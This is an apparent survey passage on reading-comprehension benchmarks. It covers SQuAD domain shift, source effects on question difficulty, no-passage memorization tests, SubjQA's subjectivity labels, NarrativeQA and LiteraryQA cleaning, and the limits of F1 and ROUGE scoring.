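| New test set | Models' average drop from SQuAD (F1) | People's drop from SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

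People's scores fell almost as much on the new Wikipedia questions as on the Reddit and Amazon ones, so informal text barely affected them. Models' scores fell only slightly on the new Wikipedia questions, so the procedure for building the new test sets explains little of their 14- and 17-point drops on Reddit and Amazon.

The researchers then checked whether the questions had changed. Answers to Amazon questions were more often adjectives, and answers to *Times* questions were more often people. In hand-labeled samples, about 20% of the Reddit and Amazon questions needed world knowledge to connect their wording to the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD. Adjusting for these differences explained very little of the drop, and Miller and colleagues did not settle on a cause.

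The scores more likely fell because the models had learned to read Wikipedia prose, which newspaper prose resembles, than because they lost the use of knowledge stored in their weights. BiDAF, a 2016 design that predates large pre-trained language models, had little such knowledge to lose, yet one version of it fell 21 points on the Amazon reviews, from 77.2 to 56.2. BERT-large fell 12 points, from 92.7 to 80.8.

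Training on several datasets helped some models and not others. On the new SQuAD test sets, Apple's MRQA system beat every SQuAD model on Reddit and Amazon text, but many MRQA systems were no more robust than models trained on SQuAD alone. All of them scored well below people. These models date from 2020 or earlier. Current models train on far more varied text, so their scores would presumably drop less.

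### Whether some sources produce harder questions

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022) tested whether harder texts lead to harder questions, using 4,340 new four-option questions, 620 for each of seven sources. The sources were children's stories from MCTest, fiction from Project Gutenberg, articles from the magazine *Slate*, school exam passages from RACE, graduate admission tests from ReClor, and Wikipedia articles on science and on the arts. Crowd workers first had to pass a test in answering and writing questions. Half of the questions came from workers who were trying to fool a strong model as they wrote.

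The researchers defined difficulty as the gap between people's accuracy and the average accuracy of eight models. On the questions with the clearest answers, the gap averaged 15 points. It was largest for the children's stories, at 21 points, and smallest for *Slate*, at 11. Passage length was unrelated to the gap (a correlation of 0.01). Readability, measured as a US school grade, had a correlation of −0.08, which is statistically significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The correlation is negative probably because people made more mistakes on complicated passages, which narrowed the gap.

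Sugawara and colleagues conclude that the source does not significantly affect difficulty. That conclusion is a little strong, because a ten-point spread between sources, with roughly 400 questions each, is probably more than chance. But the easiest texts tended to have the largest gaps, so difficult passages clearly do not reliably produce difficult questions.

The source did affect what people asked. The researchers labeled 980 questions by the kind of comprehension they required. Passages that argue a case, such as those from ReClor and *Slate*, drew more questions about logic, such as which fact would weaken the conclusion. These passages and the Gutenberg fiction also drew more questions about the overall message or the author's attitude, which Wikipedia articles seldom did. Stories drew questions about time and place. Mixing sources is therefore a reasonable way to get varied questions,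 even if no source makes them harder.

Mixing sources does not remove the habits of the people who write the questions. Training a model on the questions about six sources raised its accuracy on the seventh by 2 to 9 points, depending on the source, for questions from workers who weren't trying to fool a model. Some of that gain may come from practice with this style of question. But only 49 workers wrote the whole dataset, and any habit of theirs could carry over from children's stories to Wikipedia.

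### When the text gives away the kind of question

Text Machine Lab warned that a model trained on pooled collections like MRQA can learn which questions go with which texts. In MRQA's training data, SearchQA passages average about 750 words and are paired with clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, while SQuAD passages average under 140 words and are paired with crowdworkers' questions. A model could tell the two apart by length alone and apply whatever habits work for each dataset, which would give it a good average score from several narrow skills.

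Testing on held-out datasets limits the benefit of dataset-specific habits, since a habit learned from quiz-show clues helps little with questions about a film plot. One MRQA team, from 42Maru and Samsung, tried to keep the model from learning such habits in training. They added a second network that guessed which dataset each example came from, and trained the question-answering model to make those guesses fail. This helped on nine of the 12 held-out datasets and hurt on others. The average gain was 1.9 F1 points with a small BERT and 0.4 with a large one. Either the method did not remove much of the dataset-specific behavior, or that behavior was not the main obstacle.

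Pooling datasets can also go wrong when their texts are the same but their conventions differ. Dua, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2019) set up *ORB*, a server that tests one model on seven reading datasets, including both versions of SQuAD. Their baseline, a BERT model trained on all seven, scored 78.6 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and 39.2 on SQuAD 2.0, where about half of the questions are unanswerable. The lower score is almost exactly half of the higher one, which is what a model would get if it answered every question. The researchers also made new unanswerable questions by swapping a name in the question for another from the passage. The baseline scored practically zero on them in all four datasets they tried. They thought SQuAD 1.1 had dominated the training.

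QuAIL has the same types of question about every passage, so the type of question doesn't depend on the text. The seven-source experiment suggests that a designer has to enforce this, because writers left to themselves will ask the types of question that suit the text. QuAIL's labels also allow results to be broken down by question type, which Rogers and colleagues point out is not possible with MRQA and ORB.

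Balancing the question types limits the choice of both texts and questions. A ReClor argument with no characters or events could not support questions about duration or beliefs, so QuAIL would have to exclude it, along with the logic questions it could support. Balancing the types also doesn't remove clues in the wording, such as invented options that sound wrong for a news story.

### Whether unfamiliar sources are harder to guess

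The experiments so far mostly concern cues. Testing whether a choice of sources also keeps out parametric knowledge requires no-passage scores for each source. Sugawara and colleagues published these scores for a large DeBERTa model trained on RACE. The last column uses the same calculation as the earlier comparison of QuAIL with RACE.

| Source | Full input (%) | No passage (%) | Above-chance accuracy left without the passage |
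|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest children's stories | 83.3 | 40.7 | 27% |
| Gutenberg fiction | 85.7 | 41.6 | 27% |
| *Slate* | 84.3 | 45.1 | 34% |
| RACE exams | 82.2 | 46.5 | 38% |
| ReClor exams | 83.5 | 43.1 | 31% |
| Wikipedia, science | 86.8 | 41.1 | 26% |
| Wikipedia, arts | 84.5 | 46.9 | 37% |

If exposure mattered much here, no-passage scores should be clearly higher on Wikipedia than on the invented stories. The arts articles have the highest score, but the science articles are level with the children's stories. With about 400 questions per source, chance could produce most of the six-point spread. The scores are low throughout, perhaps because the researchers told workers to write options that nobody could eliminate without reading the passage. Even a model trained specifically for the no-passage test scored fairly low, at 46% on the ordinary questions and 41.5% on those designed to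 fool a model.

The result may not hold for current models, which have learned much more than DeBERTa had. For example, a current model doesn't need the passage to answer a Wikipedia science question about what helps many fish stay buoyant (the options are muscles, fins, a swim bladder and a streamlined body) or a RACE question about how old Mary Shelley was when she died.

Questions about the same passage can also differ in how exposed they are to common-knowledge shortcuts. Miller and colleagues give the example of a *New York Times* passage in which the writer compares his own family with Robert F. Kennedy's. One question asks how many children Kennedy had, and the answer, 11, is common knowledge. Another asks which sport the writer thought his family could field a team for, and a model that has not seen the article can only guess.

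No multi-domain reading test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have published no-passage scores for each domain. The closest is *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which tests AI agents that search the web for answers and reports scores for five topics. DeepSeek v3.2, for example, scored 45.0% on sports and 27.5% on science and technology. But the agents could use a search engine, so a gap between topics could reflect how easy the answers are to find as well as what the model already knew.

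When a model's training text is public, researchers can check exposure directly instead of using the domain as a stand-in. *NanoKnow* sorts questions by whether their answers appear in the models' training text and compares the models' scores on the two groups. For most commercial models, the no-passage test is still the practical option.

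## SubjQA: labelling questions and answers as subjective or factual

Questions about what a reviewer thought should be hard to answer from parametric knowledge, because opinions differ between writers, whereas a fact such as the number of Kennedy's children is the same in every source. A model may retain a hotel's location and general reputation from training, but only a guest's review can show whether that guest found the bathroom small.

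SubjQA pairs each question with a customer review as its passage. Bjerva, Bhutani and colleagues (2020), in *SUBJQA*, built the dataset to study subjectivity, so any resistance to answering from parametric knowledge is a side effect. They were concerned that question-answering systems had trained almost entirely on factual text, while many questions about products and services ask for opinions. Muttenthaler (2020) makes the argument about recall in *Subjective Question Answering*, a master's thesis that two of SubjQA's creators supervised. The thesis contrasts SubjQA with datasets that ask for common knowledge, such as where Barack Obama was born.

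### From reviews to questions

Earlier review datasets often used word similarity to find a review for each question, which makes word matching an easy shortcut. This search finds a review that mentions "vegan dishes" for "Is the restaurant vegan friendly?", but it would miss "perfect for a date night" as an answer to "Does the restaurant have a romantic vibe?" because the two share no words. Bjerva and colleagues instead looked for opinions that occur in reviews of the same items.

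They took reviews from six domains: hotels (from TripAdvisor), restaurants (from Yelp), and films, books, electronics and groceries (from Amazon). Software extracted each opinion as a pair, such as "impressive" and "character development". The researchers then made a large table M with a row for each item and a column for each opinion. The entry M_ij counts how often opinion j occurs in the reviews of item i. A technique called non-negative matrix factorization approximates this table with 20 numbers for each item and 20 for each opinion, none of them below zero:

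M_ij ≈ Σ_k x_ik × e_jk

Here k runs over 20 hidden features, x_ik measures how strongly item i has feature k, and e_jk measures how strongly opinion j is associated with feature k. The features aren't defined in advance. Opinions that occur in reviews of the same items get similar e_jk values, even if people word them differently.

Suppose there were only two features, which happened to correspond to "good for an evening out" and "good for a quick lunch". With invented numbers, "romantic vibe" might be (3, 1), "perfect for a date night" (2, 1) and "fast service" (0, 2). The researchers compared opinions by cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same proportions). The similarity between "romantic vibe" and "perfect for a date night" is (3×2 + 1×1) / (√10 × √5) = 0.99, and between "romantic vibe" and "fast service" it is 2 / (√10 × 2) = 0.32.

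Only opinions with a similarity of at least 0.8 counted as neighbors. The researchers also dropped neighbors with nearly the same wording, because those would have made for easy questions. The pipeline therefore helps prevent shortcuts based on word matching rather than common knowledge.

Crowd workers then wrote a question about each selected opinion. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for subjqa* gives the example of "good keyboard", which might lead to "Is this keyboard any good?" Each question was paired with a review that mentions a neighboring opinion, such as "responsive keys". Workers read the question and review, then highlighted the shortest answer or marked the question as unanswerable. They also rated the subjectivity of the question and the answer from 1 to 5.

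SubjQA has 10,098 question-review pairs by the paper's own total, although the published training, development and test sets add up to 11,517. About 73% of the questions are subjective, and about 65% are answerable. Answers average six to seven words, compared with two or three in SQuAD, and most are whole clauses. In the paper's sample of 100 answerable questions, 18% had an answer worded much like the question, 28% had a paraphrase, and 43% had an indirect answer, such as "so much action" for a question about a film's plot. The other 11% had noisy or wrong answers.

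### What the fall from 92.9 to 30.5 measures

The researchers first tested four models trained only on SQuAD. These models scored up to 92.9 F1 on SQuAD itself, but the best of them averaged 30.5 across SubjQA's six domains.

The low scores may not be due to subjectivity alone, because several things changed at once. About 35% of SubjQA's questions are unanswerable. Bjerva and colleagues cite the original SQuAD, which has practically no such questions, so their models were not trained to abstain. (Hugging Face's card mentions SQuAD 2.0 instead, but the low scores fit the original better.) A program that abstained on every question would have scored about 35 F1, higher than all four models.

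A rough calculation separates some of the causes, assuming that the best model was BERT and that it never abstained. BERT-large kept about 87% of its score on SQuAD-style questions about Amazon reviews, and the calculation uses this figure to estimate the effect of the change of text.

| What changes | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (SQuAD) | 92.9 |
| 35% of the questions have no answer | about 60 |
| The passages are also customer reviews | about 53 |
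| SubjQA, as measured | 30.5 |

On these assumptions, the unanswerable questions alone account for about half of the fall. The remaining 22 points reflect a combination of subjectivity, noisy answers, a different style of question and longer answers. For example, if the reference is "ending was absolutely awesome" and a model trained on SQuAD's short answers marks only "awesome", it identifies the right opinion but gets an F1 of 40.

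Muttenthaler's results support the same conclusion. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 39.7 F1 on SubjQA after training on the original SQuAD, 61.7 after training on part of SQuAD 2.0, and 76.5 after training on SubjQA itself. Switching from the original SQuAD to part of SQuAD 2.0 therefore closed 22 of the 37 points between the lowest and highest scores, without any training on reviews or subjective questions.

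### Training models to predict subjectivity

Bjerva and colleagues trained the models on each SubjQA domain, which raised the best average F1 from 30.5 to 74.1. They then built a model that learned to mark the answer and, at the same time, to predict whether the question and answer were subjective. It needs the subjectivity labels only in training, and it averaged 76.3 F1. The paper describes this model as an extension of FastQA, an older design than BERT, so the two averages may not come from the same underlying model.

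Comparing factual and subjective questions is more informative than the first drop, because both kinds are about the same reviews, so a change of domain can't explain a difference between them. The researchers report that the gain from training on SubjQA differed by as much as 23.4 points between the two kinds. They give only this maximum, whereas they give full figures for the added subjectivity task. They don't say outright which kind gained more, but their argument requires it to be the factual one.

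| Change in F1 from adding the subjectivity task | Factual questions | Subjective questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | +18.9 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Restaurants | +13.9 | +8.2 | +5.7 |
| Films | +14.3 | +5.4 | +3.1 |
| Books | +14.7 | +7.1 | +4.1 |
| Electronics | +13.3 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Groceries | +10.7 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| Average | +14.3 | +3.6 | +2.1 |

The task improved exact match in every domain. F1 fell for groceries and stayed level for electronics, although Bjerva and colleagues write that it also improved in every domain.

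In the last column, the change for all questions should lie between the changes for factual and subjective questions, but in every row it is lower than both. This is probably because the first two columns cover only answerable questions, and the model got worse at the unanswerable ones. If so, the averages imply that it lost about 5 points on those. The extra task, then, may mainly have made the model more willing to answer. That fits the researchers' check of ten of BERT's errors, in which BERT had often abstained, mostly on subjective questions, although the review contained an answer.

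The researchers attribute the larger gains on factual questions to existing techniques already being tuned for such questions. This seems backwards, since a model that is already good at something has less room to improve. Factual questions also make up only about a quarter of each test set, roughly 70 to 150 per domain, so the figures for them are less stable.

### How far to trust the labels

All of these comparisons depend on the subjectivity labels, but Bjerva and colleagues don't report how often two workers gave the same question the same rating. They also don't report how well people do on the questions, so there is no human score to compare with the 76.3.

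The conversion of ratings into labels is also doubtful. On the scale, 1 is the most subjective, and according to Hugging Face any score below 4 counts as subjective. That includes the middle rating of 3, which raises the 73%. The published examples don't follow this rule. Hugging Face's sample question, "What are the parts like?", is rated 2 but labelled "not subjective". In a sample on the project's GitHub page, *SubjQA*, the question "How well does the speaker work for you?" and the answer "speakers are too quiet" are both rated 1 but labelled "not subjective".

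The dataset also includes an automatic subjectivity score from TextBlob, a program that looks words up in a list. In the two samples, all four labels match this score. The one item marked subjective, "This is a wonderfully written book", has the maximum score of 1, and the others score 0 or 0.33. Four labels are too few to prove that the whole dataset works this way, but anyone who uses SubjQA would do better to start from the workers' ratings.

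A model should be able to learn the labels if they mark a real difference in the text. BERT matched them only 62.8% of the time on SubjQA, compared with 88.2% on a standard set of film-review sentences. Always answering "subjective" would be right for about 73% of SubjQA's questions, so 62.8% is a poor result unless the researchers balanced the two classes for the test. They suggest that the mix of six domains made the task harder.

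Muttenthaler concludes that SubjQA's labels are either of poor quality or too ambiguous for a yes-or-no task. The best classifier in the thesis reached a macro F1 (the average of the scores for the two labels) of 54, which Muttenthaler considers hardly better than tossing a coin. In another experiment, the model had to sort questions into SubjQA subjective, SubjQA factual and SQuAD. It separated SQuAD from SubjQA perfectly but could not tell SubjQA's subjective and factual questions apart. The thesis also lists some strange labels, such as objective for "How good is the camera of the nook?" with the answer "the camera is excellent", and subjective for "Do you want some tea?" with the answer "I drink Lipton iced tea". Muttenthaler recommends treating SubjQA as an entirely subjective dataset.

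Most of the SubjQA questions labeled factual are probably opinion questions that a worker happened to rate differently. Every question in the dataset starts from an opinion expressed in a review, and few opinions would lead a worker to ask "How much does this product weigh?", which is Hugging Face's example of a factual question.

The labels also give little opportunity to study mixed pairs, in which a subjective question has a factual answer or the reverse. The paper emphasizes that such pairs can occur, but they make up only 2.6% of the total. The same worker rated both the question and the answer, so one rating may well have influenced the other.

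### Questions that are unanswerable by accident

SubjQA has unanswerable questions mostly because its automatic matching of opinions was imprecise, whereas workers wrote SQuAD 2.0's on purpose. The researchers found that only 35% to 50% of the matched opinions were related, depending on the domain. For example, their appendix lists "good script" as a neighbor of "satisfying ending", but a review that praises the script may not mention the ending.

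Bjerva and colleagues also report that about 48% of 50 randomly chosen pairs were unanswerable because the two opinions were unrelated. Only about 35% of all pairs are unanswerable for any reason, so the 50 were presumably drawn from the unanswerable ones. If so, roughly one pair in six in the whole dataset is unanswerable because the matching failed. The researchers argue that such pairs are still harder and more valuable than random ones, since the review is at least about the right sort of thing. That may be so, but these pairs test whether a model can detect that a topic is missing, which has little to do with subjectivity.

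The matching also produced questions with false assumptions. For example, "Why is the camera of poor quality?" is paired with a review that describes the camera as "decent (as phone cameras go)".

### Muttenthaler's follow-up

Muttenthaler tried about two dozen ways of adding subjectivity prediction to DistilBERT's training and found no significant gain over training on question answering alone. The plain model scored 76.5 F1 and the best variant 77.0. Several of the best variants, including the top one, used adversarial training, which in its simplest form rewards the model for getting the subjectivity labels wrong. A model that does equally well when trained against the labels can't be benefiting from them. Muttenthaler thinks the extra task acted as random noise, which can make training slightly more robust. The 2-point gain that Bjerva and colleagues found therefore needs another explanation,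 such as a greater tendency to answer.

The plain model probably got most of its points by abstaining. Muttenthaler's copy of SubjQA has 20,300 examples, about twice the published total, and 56% of the training examples are unanswerable. If the test set is similar, always abstaining would score 56. The plain model's exact-match score (76.0) is also almost the same as its F1 (76.5). Answers are about seven words long, so a model that attempted many of them should often be partly right, and partial credit would push its F1 well above exact match.

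A companion paper, *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers* (Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva, 2020), offers better evidence about word matching. It describes a small network trained to predict whether a model's answer was right. Using only surface features, such as answer length and words shared with the question, the network reached a macro F1 of 87 on SQuAD and 62 on SubjQA. Shared words are evidently a much weaker sign of a correct answer on SubjQA, as the pipeline's designers intended. Adding information from the model's internal states raised the SubjQA score to 76 but barely changed the SQuAD score.

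### Familiar films and books

Neither Bjerva and colleagues nor Muttenthaler tested models without the passages. The closest evidence about familiarity is Muttenthaler's breakdown of results by domain. A model trained only on SQuAD did best on films and books, and Muttenthaler suggests this is because Wikipedia probably has more paragraphs about them than about restaurants or groceries. A simpler explanation may lie in the shares of unanswerable questions reported by Bjerva and colleagues.

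| Domain | Unanswerable questions | Exact match, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Exact match, trained on SubjQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 44% | 81.8% | 87.6% |
| Books | 47% | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| Electronics | 41% | 65.5% | 81.0% |
| Groceries | 35% | 52.2% | 74.6% |
| Restaurants | 39% | 42.9% | 71.8% |
| Hotels | 22% | 28.8% | 55.9% |

The models did best where the most questions have no answer, as one would expect if they earned most of their points by abstaining. Familiarity with films and books may have played a part, but these scores are not evidence of it.

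Testing a model without the review would not show whether opinions resist recall. SubjQA's questions rarely name the item, and "Is the main character a good actor?" could be about any film. The model would have nothing to recall and should abstain, so its score would mostly reflect the share of unanswerable questions. A low score on the answerable ones would show that the questions are incomplete, not that opinions resist recall.

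A fairer test would add the item's name. One review is of Yann Martel's novel *Life of Pi*, and the question is about the most exciting part of the story. A current model could name an exciting part without reading the review, but it could not guess which part this reviewer had in mind, let alone the reviewer's words. Recall might be more useful for questions about quality. Most reviewers of a popular product tend to agree, so a model that has learned the product's reputation could often guess whether a given reviewer liked it. The risk is greater because the researchers built their table of opinions from items with more than 10,000 reviews, which are the most likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

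A designer could rule this out by asking the same question about two reviews that disagree, much as the recorded-speech dataset has equal numbers of speeches for and against each topic. SubjQA could supply only a few such cases, because its 10,098 question-answer pairs contain about 8,900 distinct questions. A recent model may also have trained on SubjQA, since its reviews come from public collections and its questions and answers are on GitHub and Hugging Face.

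### Later tests of subjective question answering

Nobody seems to have published a test of a 2025 or 2026 language model on SubjQA. *Who's Asking?* (2025) studies whether models change their factual answers depending on who is asking. It uses SubjQA as one source of human subjectivity labels to train a filter that removes opinion questions from factual datasets. This is a reasonable use because SubjQA's questions are nearly all subjective, but a filter that learns from its factual label would inherit that label's problems.

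Testing a current model on SubjQA would also require a scoring method other than F1. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had eight language models answer questions from four other datasets with short answers, and compared the automatic scores with human judgements. The correlation was 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best language model acting as judge. F1 would probably do even worse on SubjQA, because its answers are longer and an opinion can be worded in more ways than a date.

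Researchers have meanwhile moved to other tasks. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, a 2025 survey by Song, Gao and colleagues, covers eight tasks, including sentiment, sarcasm and humor, but not question answering. *Exploring the Performance of Large Language Models on Subjective Span Identification Tasks* (2025) is the closest to SubjQA in format. In it, models mark the words that carry a sentiment, an insult or a claim, but there are no questions, so it tests only half of what SubjQA does.

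Other work keeps subjective questions but drops the single correct answer. *AdvisorQA* (2024) tests models on giving advice about detailed personal problems, and argues that word-overlap scores can't measure which advice people would prefer. *Argument-Based Comparative Question Answering* (2025) scores answers to comparative questions on 15 criteria, and GPT-4 gave the best answers of the models tested. These are probably better ways to judge answers to questions of opinion. But a model can give good advice using what it learned in training, so a high score on *AdvisorQA* is not evidence that it can tell from a text what someone else thought.

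## Questions about plot and motive: NarrativeQA, QuALITY and LiteraryQA

Like SubjQA's questions about reviewers, a question about why a character did something asks what somebody thinks, but in a novel the evidence can be scattered over several hundred pages. That looked like a good defence against shortcuts in 2017, when most reading tests used short passages. In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) suspected that crowd workers who write questions with a short text in front of them mostly ask about single sentences, so they did not show the text to the people writing questions for their dataset, NarrativeQA.

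### Writing questions from a summary

The researchers collected 1,572 stories and matched each with its Wikipedia plot summary. About half were books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright works, and the rest were film scripts from the web. Crowd workers saw only the summary and wrote ten questions with answers in their own words. They were told to imagine testing students who had read the full story but not the summary, and the form blocked copying. Other workers then answered each question from the summary to provide a second reference answer. They judged only 2.3% of the questions unanswerable.

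The model gets the full story, which averages about 60,000 tokens (units of text, mostly words and punctuation marks), compared with about 650 for a summary.

One question, about the film *Ghostbusters II*, asks how Oscar is related to Dana. The summary states that Dana has had a son, Oscar. In the script, a man makes faces at nine-month-old Oscar and tells Dana that she has a good-looking kid. The answer, "her son", doesn't appear in that scene, so a reader has to infer it. Across the dataset, 44% of the answers occur word for word in the summary and 30% in the full story.

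NarrativeQA's questions are less about plot than its method might suggest. Most are short and ask who people are or what happened to them. Of the 46,765 questions, 38% begin with "what", 23% with "who" and 10% with "why", and answers average fewer than five tokens. Some questions still require information from several scenes. In *Jacob's Ladder*, for example, the script describes Jacob's stab wound early on but reveals only at the end that it killed him.

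### The original scores

Kočiský and colleagues scored answers mainly with measures of word overlap. One of these, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two answers share in the same order, allowing gaps, and converts its length into a score from 0 to 100. No model of the time could process a whole book, so for questions on the full stories, a search program first picked out 200-word chunks that resembled the question.

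| ROUGE-L on the test questions | Given the summary | Given the full story |
|---|---|---|
| Neural model with no text, only the question | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Neural model that copies words from the text | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Neural model that selects a span | 36.3 | 6.2 |
| Best span, chosen by looking at the answer | 59.9 | 49.9 |
| Second worker's answer | 57.0 | |

With the full story, the best model scored less than a point higher than a model given no story. In an easier version, where models ranked the roughly 30 answers written for the same story, the model without the story did better than those given excerpts. The researchers took the large gap between models and people as a sign that the task was hard. It was, but the scores mostly reflect how badly the search for relevant scenes worked, so they are poor evidence of whether a model would have understood the right scene if it had found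 it.

The bottom row is a reason to treat the measure with caution, because two people who answered the same question from the same summary got only 57 when the researchers scored one answer against the other.

The model that was given no text had little chance to use knowledge from its training, because the researchers replaced names with markers such as "@entity42". Later tests usually leave the names in.

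### Stories that models have met before

When the names are left in, a model that knows *Ghostbusters II* can say who Oscar is without the script. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) objected in *QuALITY* that NarrativeQA's sources are usually famous, so a language model's training data will include plenty of discussion of them. The books themselves are also common training material. One system described below uses a model trained on about 28,000 Project Gutenberg books. The summaries that the questions came from are on Wikipedia.

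Some questions don't even need that much. One of Kočiský's examples is the year in which Rogers wakes from his long sleep. The answer is 2419, and the story's title is *Armageddon 2419 A.D.*

In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026), researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 only a film's title and year. The models answered 39% to 41% of 779 questions correctly, where chance was 25%. The researchers attribute this to memorization, but they don't separate it from the effect of weak distractors, which could explain some of the result. To bring the average down to chance, they removed 151 questions, which were 19% of the total but 39% of the questions about representation and 24% of those about symbolism. Those categories are small (36 and 29 questions), so the rates are rough, but they give no reason to think that questions of interpretation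 are safer from recall than questions of fact.

Some benchmarks also drop the full-length books that made NarrativeQA unusual. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a widely used suite of tests, includes NarrativeQA but gives the model the summary instead of the book. It uses one question per story and scores the answers with F1. The workers wrote the questions from those summaries, so the task is close to an ordinary short-passage test. Anyone comparing NarrativeQA scores has to check which text the model received.

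### What LiteraryQA cleaned up

Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025), in *LiteraryQA*, suspected that errors in the data caused some of the low scores on NarrativeQA. They checked the 177 books in the test set by hand. Eight were paired with a summary of a different work, which made their questions unanswerable. The researchers removed these eight, 20 plays, 11 texts that weren't narratives and all the film scripts, which left 138 books. They also stripped out about 3,000 tokens per book of Project Gutenberg headers, license text and stray web formatting.

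To correct the questions and answers, the researchers gave a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the summary and had it fix anything ungrammatical, false or incomplete. It changed 38% of the question-answer pairs, but this is not the error rate because many of the changes only reworded acceptable text. Two of the researchers checked 176 of the changed pairs. About 95% were right when the model had changed only the question or only the answers, but 65% were right when it had changed both, so the researchers discarded all 308 pairs of that kind. Removing duplicates left 3,785 questions.

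The model checked everything against the summary, so the cleaning could not catch errors in the summary itself, and a careful reader of the novel can still lose points because of them.

Bonomo and colleagues also ran the test that Kočiský's group could not have run in 2017, giving five open models the title alone, then the whole book, then the summary. Another model, Prometheus 2, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

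| Model | Title only | Whole book | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.81 | 2.98 | 4.17 |
| NExtLong, 8B | 1.68 | 2.84 | 4.09 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 1.61 | 2.84 | 3.98 |
| GLM-4, 9B | 1.59 | 3.15 | 4.11 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 1.89 | 3.12 | 4.11 |

(The B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size.) The lowest possible mark is 1, so Llama scored 0.81 points above the minimum with only the title and 1.98 above it with the book. The first figure is 41% of the second, and across the five models this share runs from 27% to 42%. These are small models, which store far less knowledge than the large commercial ones. A large model would probably score higher with only the title, but the researchers published no title-only scores for the two commercial models in their study.

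The last two columns differ by about a point for every model. Summaries are typically under 500 words and contain many of the answers almost verbatim, so a high score on the summary version is poor evidence that a model could answer the questions from the novel.

The results for newer models don't include a title-only comparison. In *Storyline Trees*, Ou and Lapata (2026) tested Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. Given the text, shortened where it was too long to fit, it answered 60% of the LiteraryQA questions correctly. Their method divides a novel into scenes, groups them under plotlines, and lets the model choose which plotline to look up next. This raised the score to 69%. On NovelQA, another benchmark of whole novels, a smaller model using this method correctly answered 66% of the questions that need one piece of evidence and 30% of those that need several. The improvement over other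 ways of using the same book must come from better use of the text, but it is unclear how much of the 60% the model already knew.

### Marking an answer in free words

When a model writes its own answer, it has no options to eliminate, which removes the shortcuts behind the option-only scores on RACE and CosmosQA. The answers are harder to score, though, and automatic metrics can miss correct ones. One LiteraryQA question is about what happened to Anne's mother before the novel begins. The reference answers are "Dead" and "She is dead", and a model wrote that Anne's mother died when Anne was young. Exact match, ROUGE-L and METEOR, another overlap measure, all gave this answer zero. They also gave zero to "Bêlit" where the reference was "Belit".

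To measure how much this matters, Bonomo and colleagues had seven models answer 500 questions from each dataset, and two of the researchers marked all 7,000 answers by hand. They then compared the ranking of the models under each automatic score with the ranking from the human marks, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

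| Automatic score | τ on NarrativeQA | τ on LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| METEOR, which also counts synonyms and word stems | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Prometheus 2, given the reference answers | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Prometheus 2, also given the summary | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1, also given the summary | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also given the summary | 0.58 | 0.52 |

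Ranking by F1 puts about 53% of the pairs in the same order as people do, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Prometheus 2, when given the summary, matches people's order on about 84%. On the full LiteraryQA test, NExtLong had the highest F1 of the seven models but the lowest score from Prometheus 2. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest Prometheus 2 score and the second-lowest F1. F1 tends to fall as an answer's length moves away from that of the reference.

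The researchers present the higher τ on LiteraryQA as proof that the cleaning worked. The results for the overlap measures and Prometheus 2 support this, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with people slightly less on the cleaned data when it had the summary, as did GPT-4.1 when it had only the reference answers. The ranking of the judges is uncertain, because seven models make only 21 pairs and the 95% interval for the best result in the table runs from 0.33 to 0.98. The evidence that F1 and ROUGE-L fail on this kind of question is much stronger.

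### ELI5: long answers and repeated questions

Longer answers make the scoring problem worse. ELI5 is a dataset of questions, such as why almost all boats are white, and their answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Models write a paragraph in response, usually based on Wikipedia passages fetched by a search program. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that took first place on the public ranking for this task, then investigated why it ranked first.

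Replacing the retrieved passages with random Wikipedia paragraphs lowered the ROUGE-L score only from 24.4 to 24.2. People who compared the two sets of answers preferred those written with the proper passages 40% of the time and those written with random passages 33% of the time, with the rest ties. When a setting made the model's wording more varied, they slightly preferred the answers written with random passages. The system was writing from knowledge stored in its parameters and taking almost nothing from the retrieved text.

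Part of the explanation is that the model had already seen many of the test questions in other words. Crowd workers compared 300 validation questions (ones set aside for checking a trained model) with the most similar questions in the training set, and 81% had at least one paraphrase there. ELI5 had been filtered for such repeats by comparing words, a method that misses paraphrases.

Krishna and colleagues call this a major reason why the system could ignore its passages. Their own breakdown is less clear. The system's ROUGE-L was 24.3 on the questions with a paraphrase in the training set and 24.8 on those without, although the second group had only 53 questions. Either the repeats helped less than the 81% suggests, or ROUGE-L can't detect the help. The second is quite likely, considering what else gets a good score:

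| Answer to the validation questions | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier published system | 16.1 |
| A random answer from the training set | 16.2 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest answer written by a person | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

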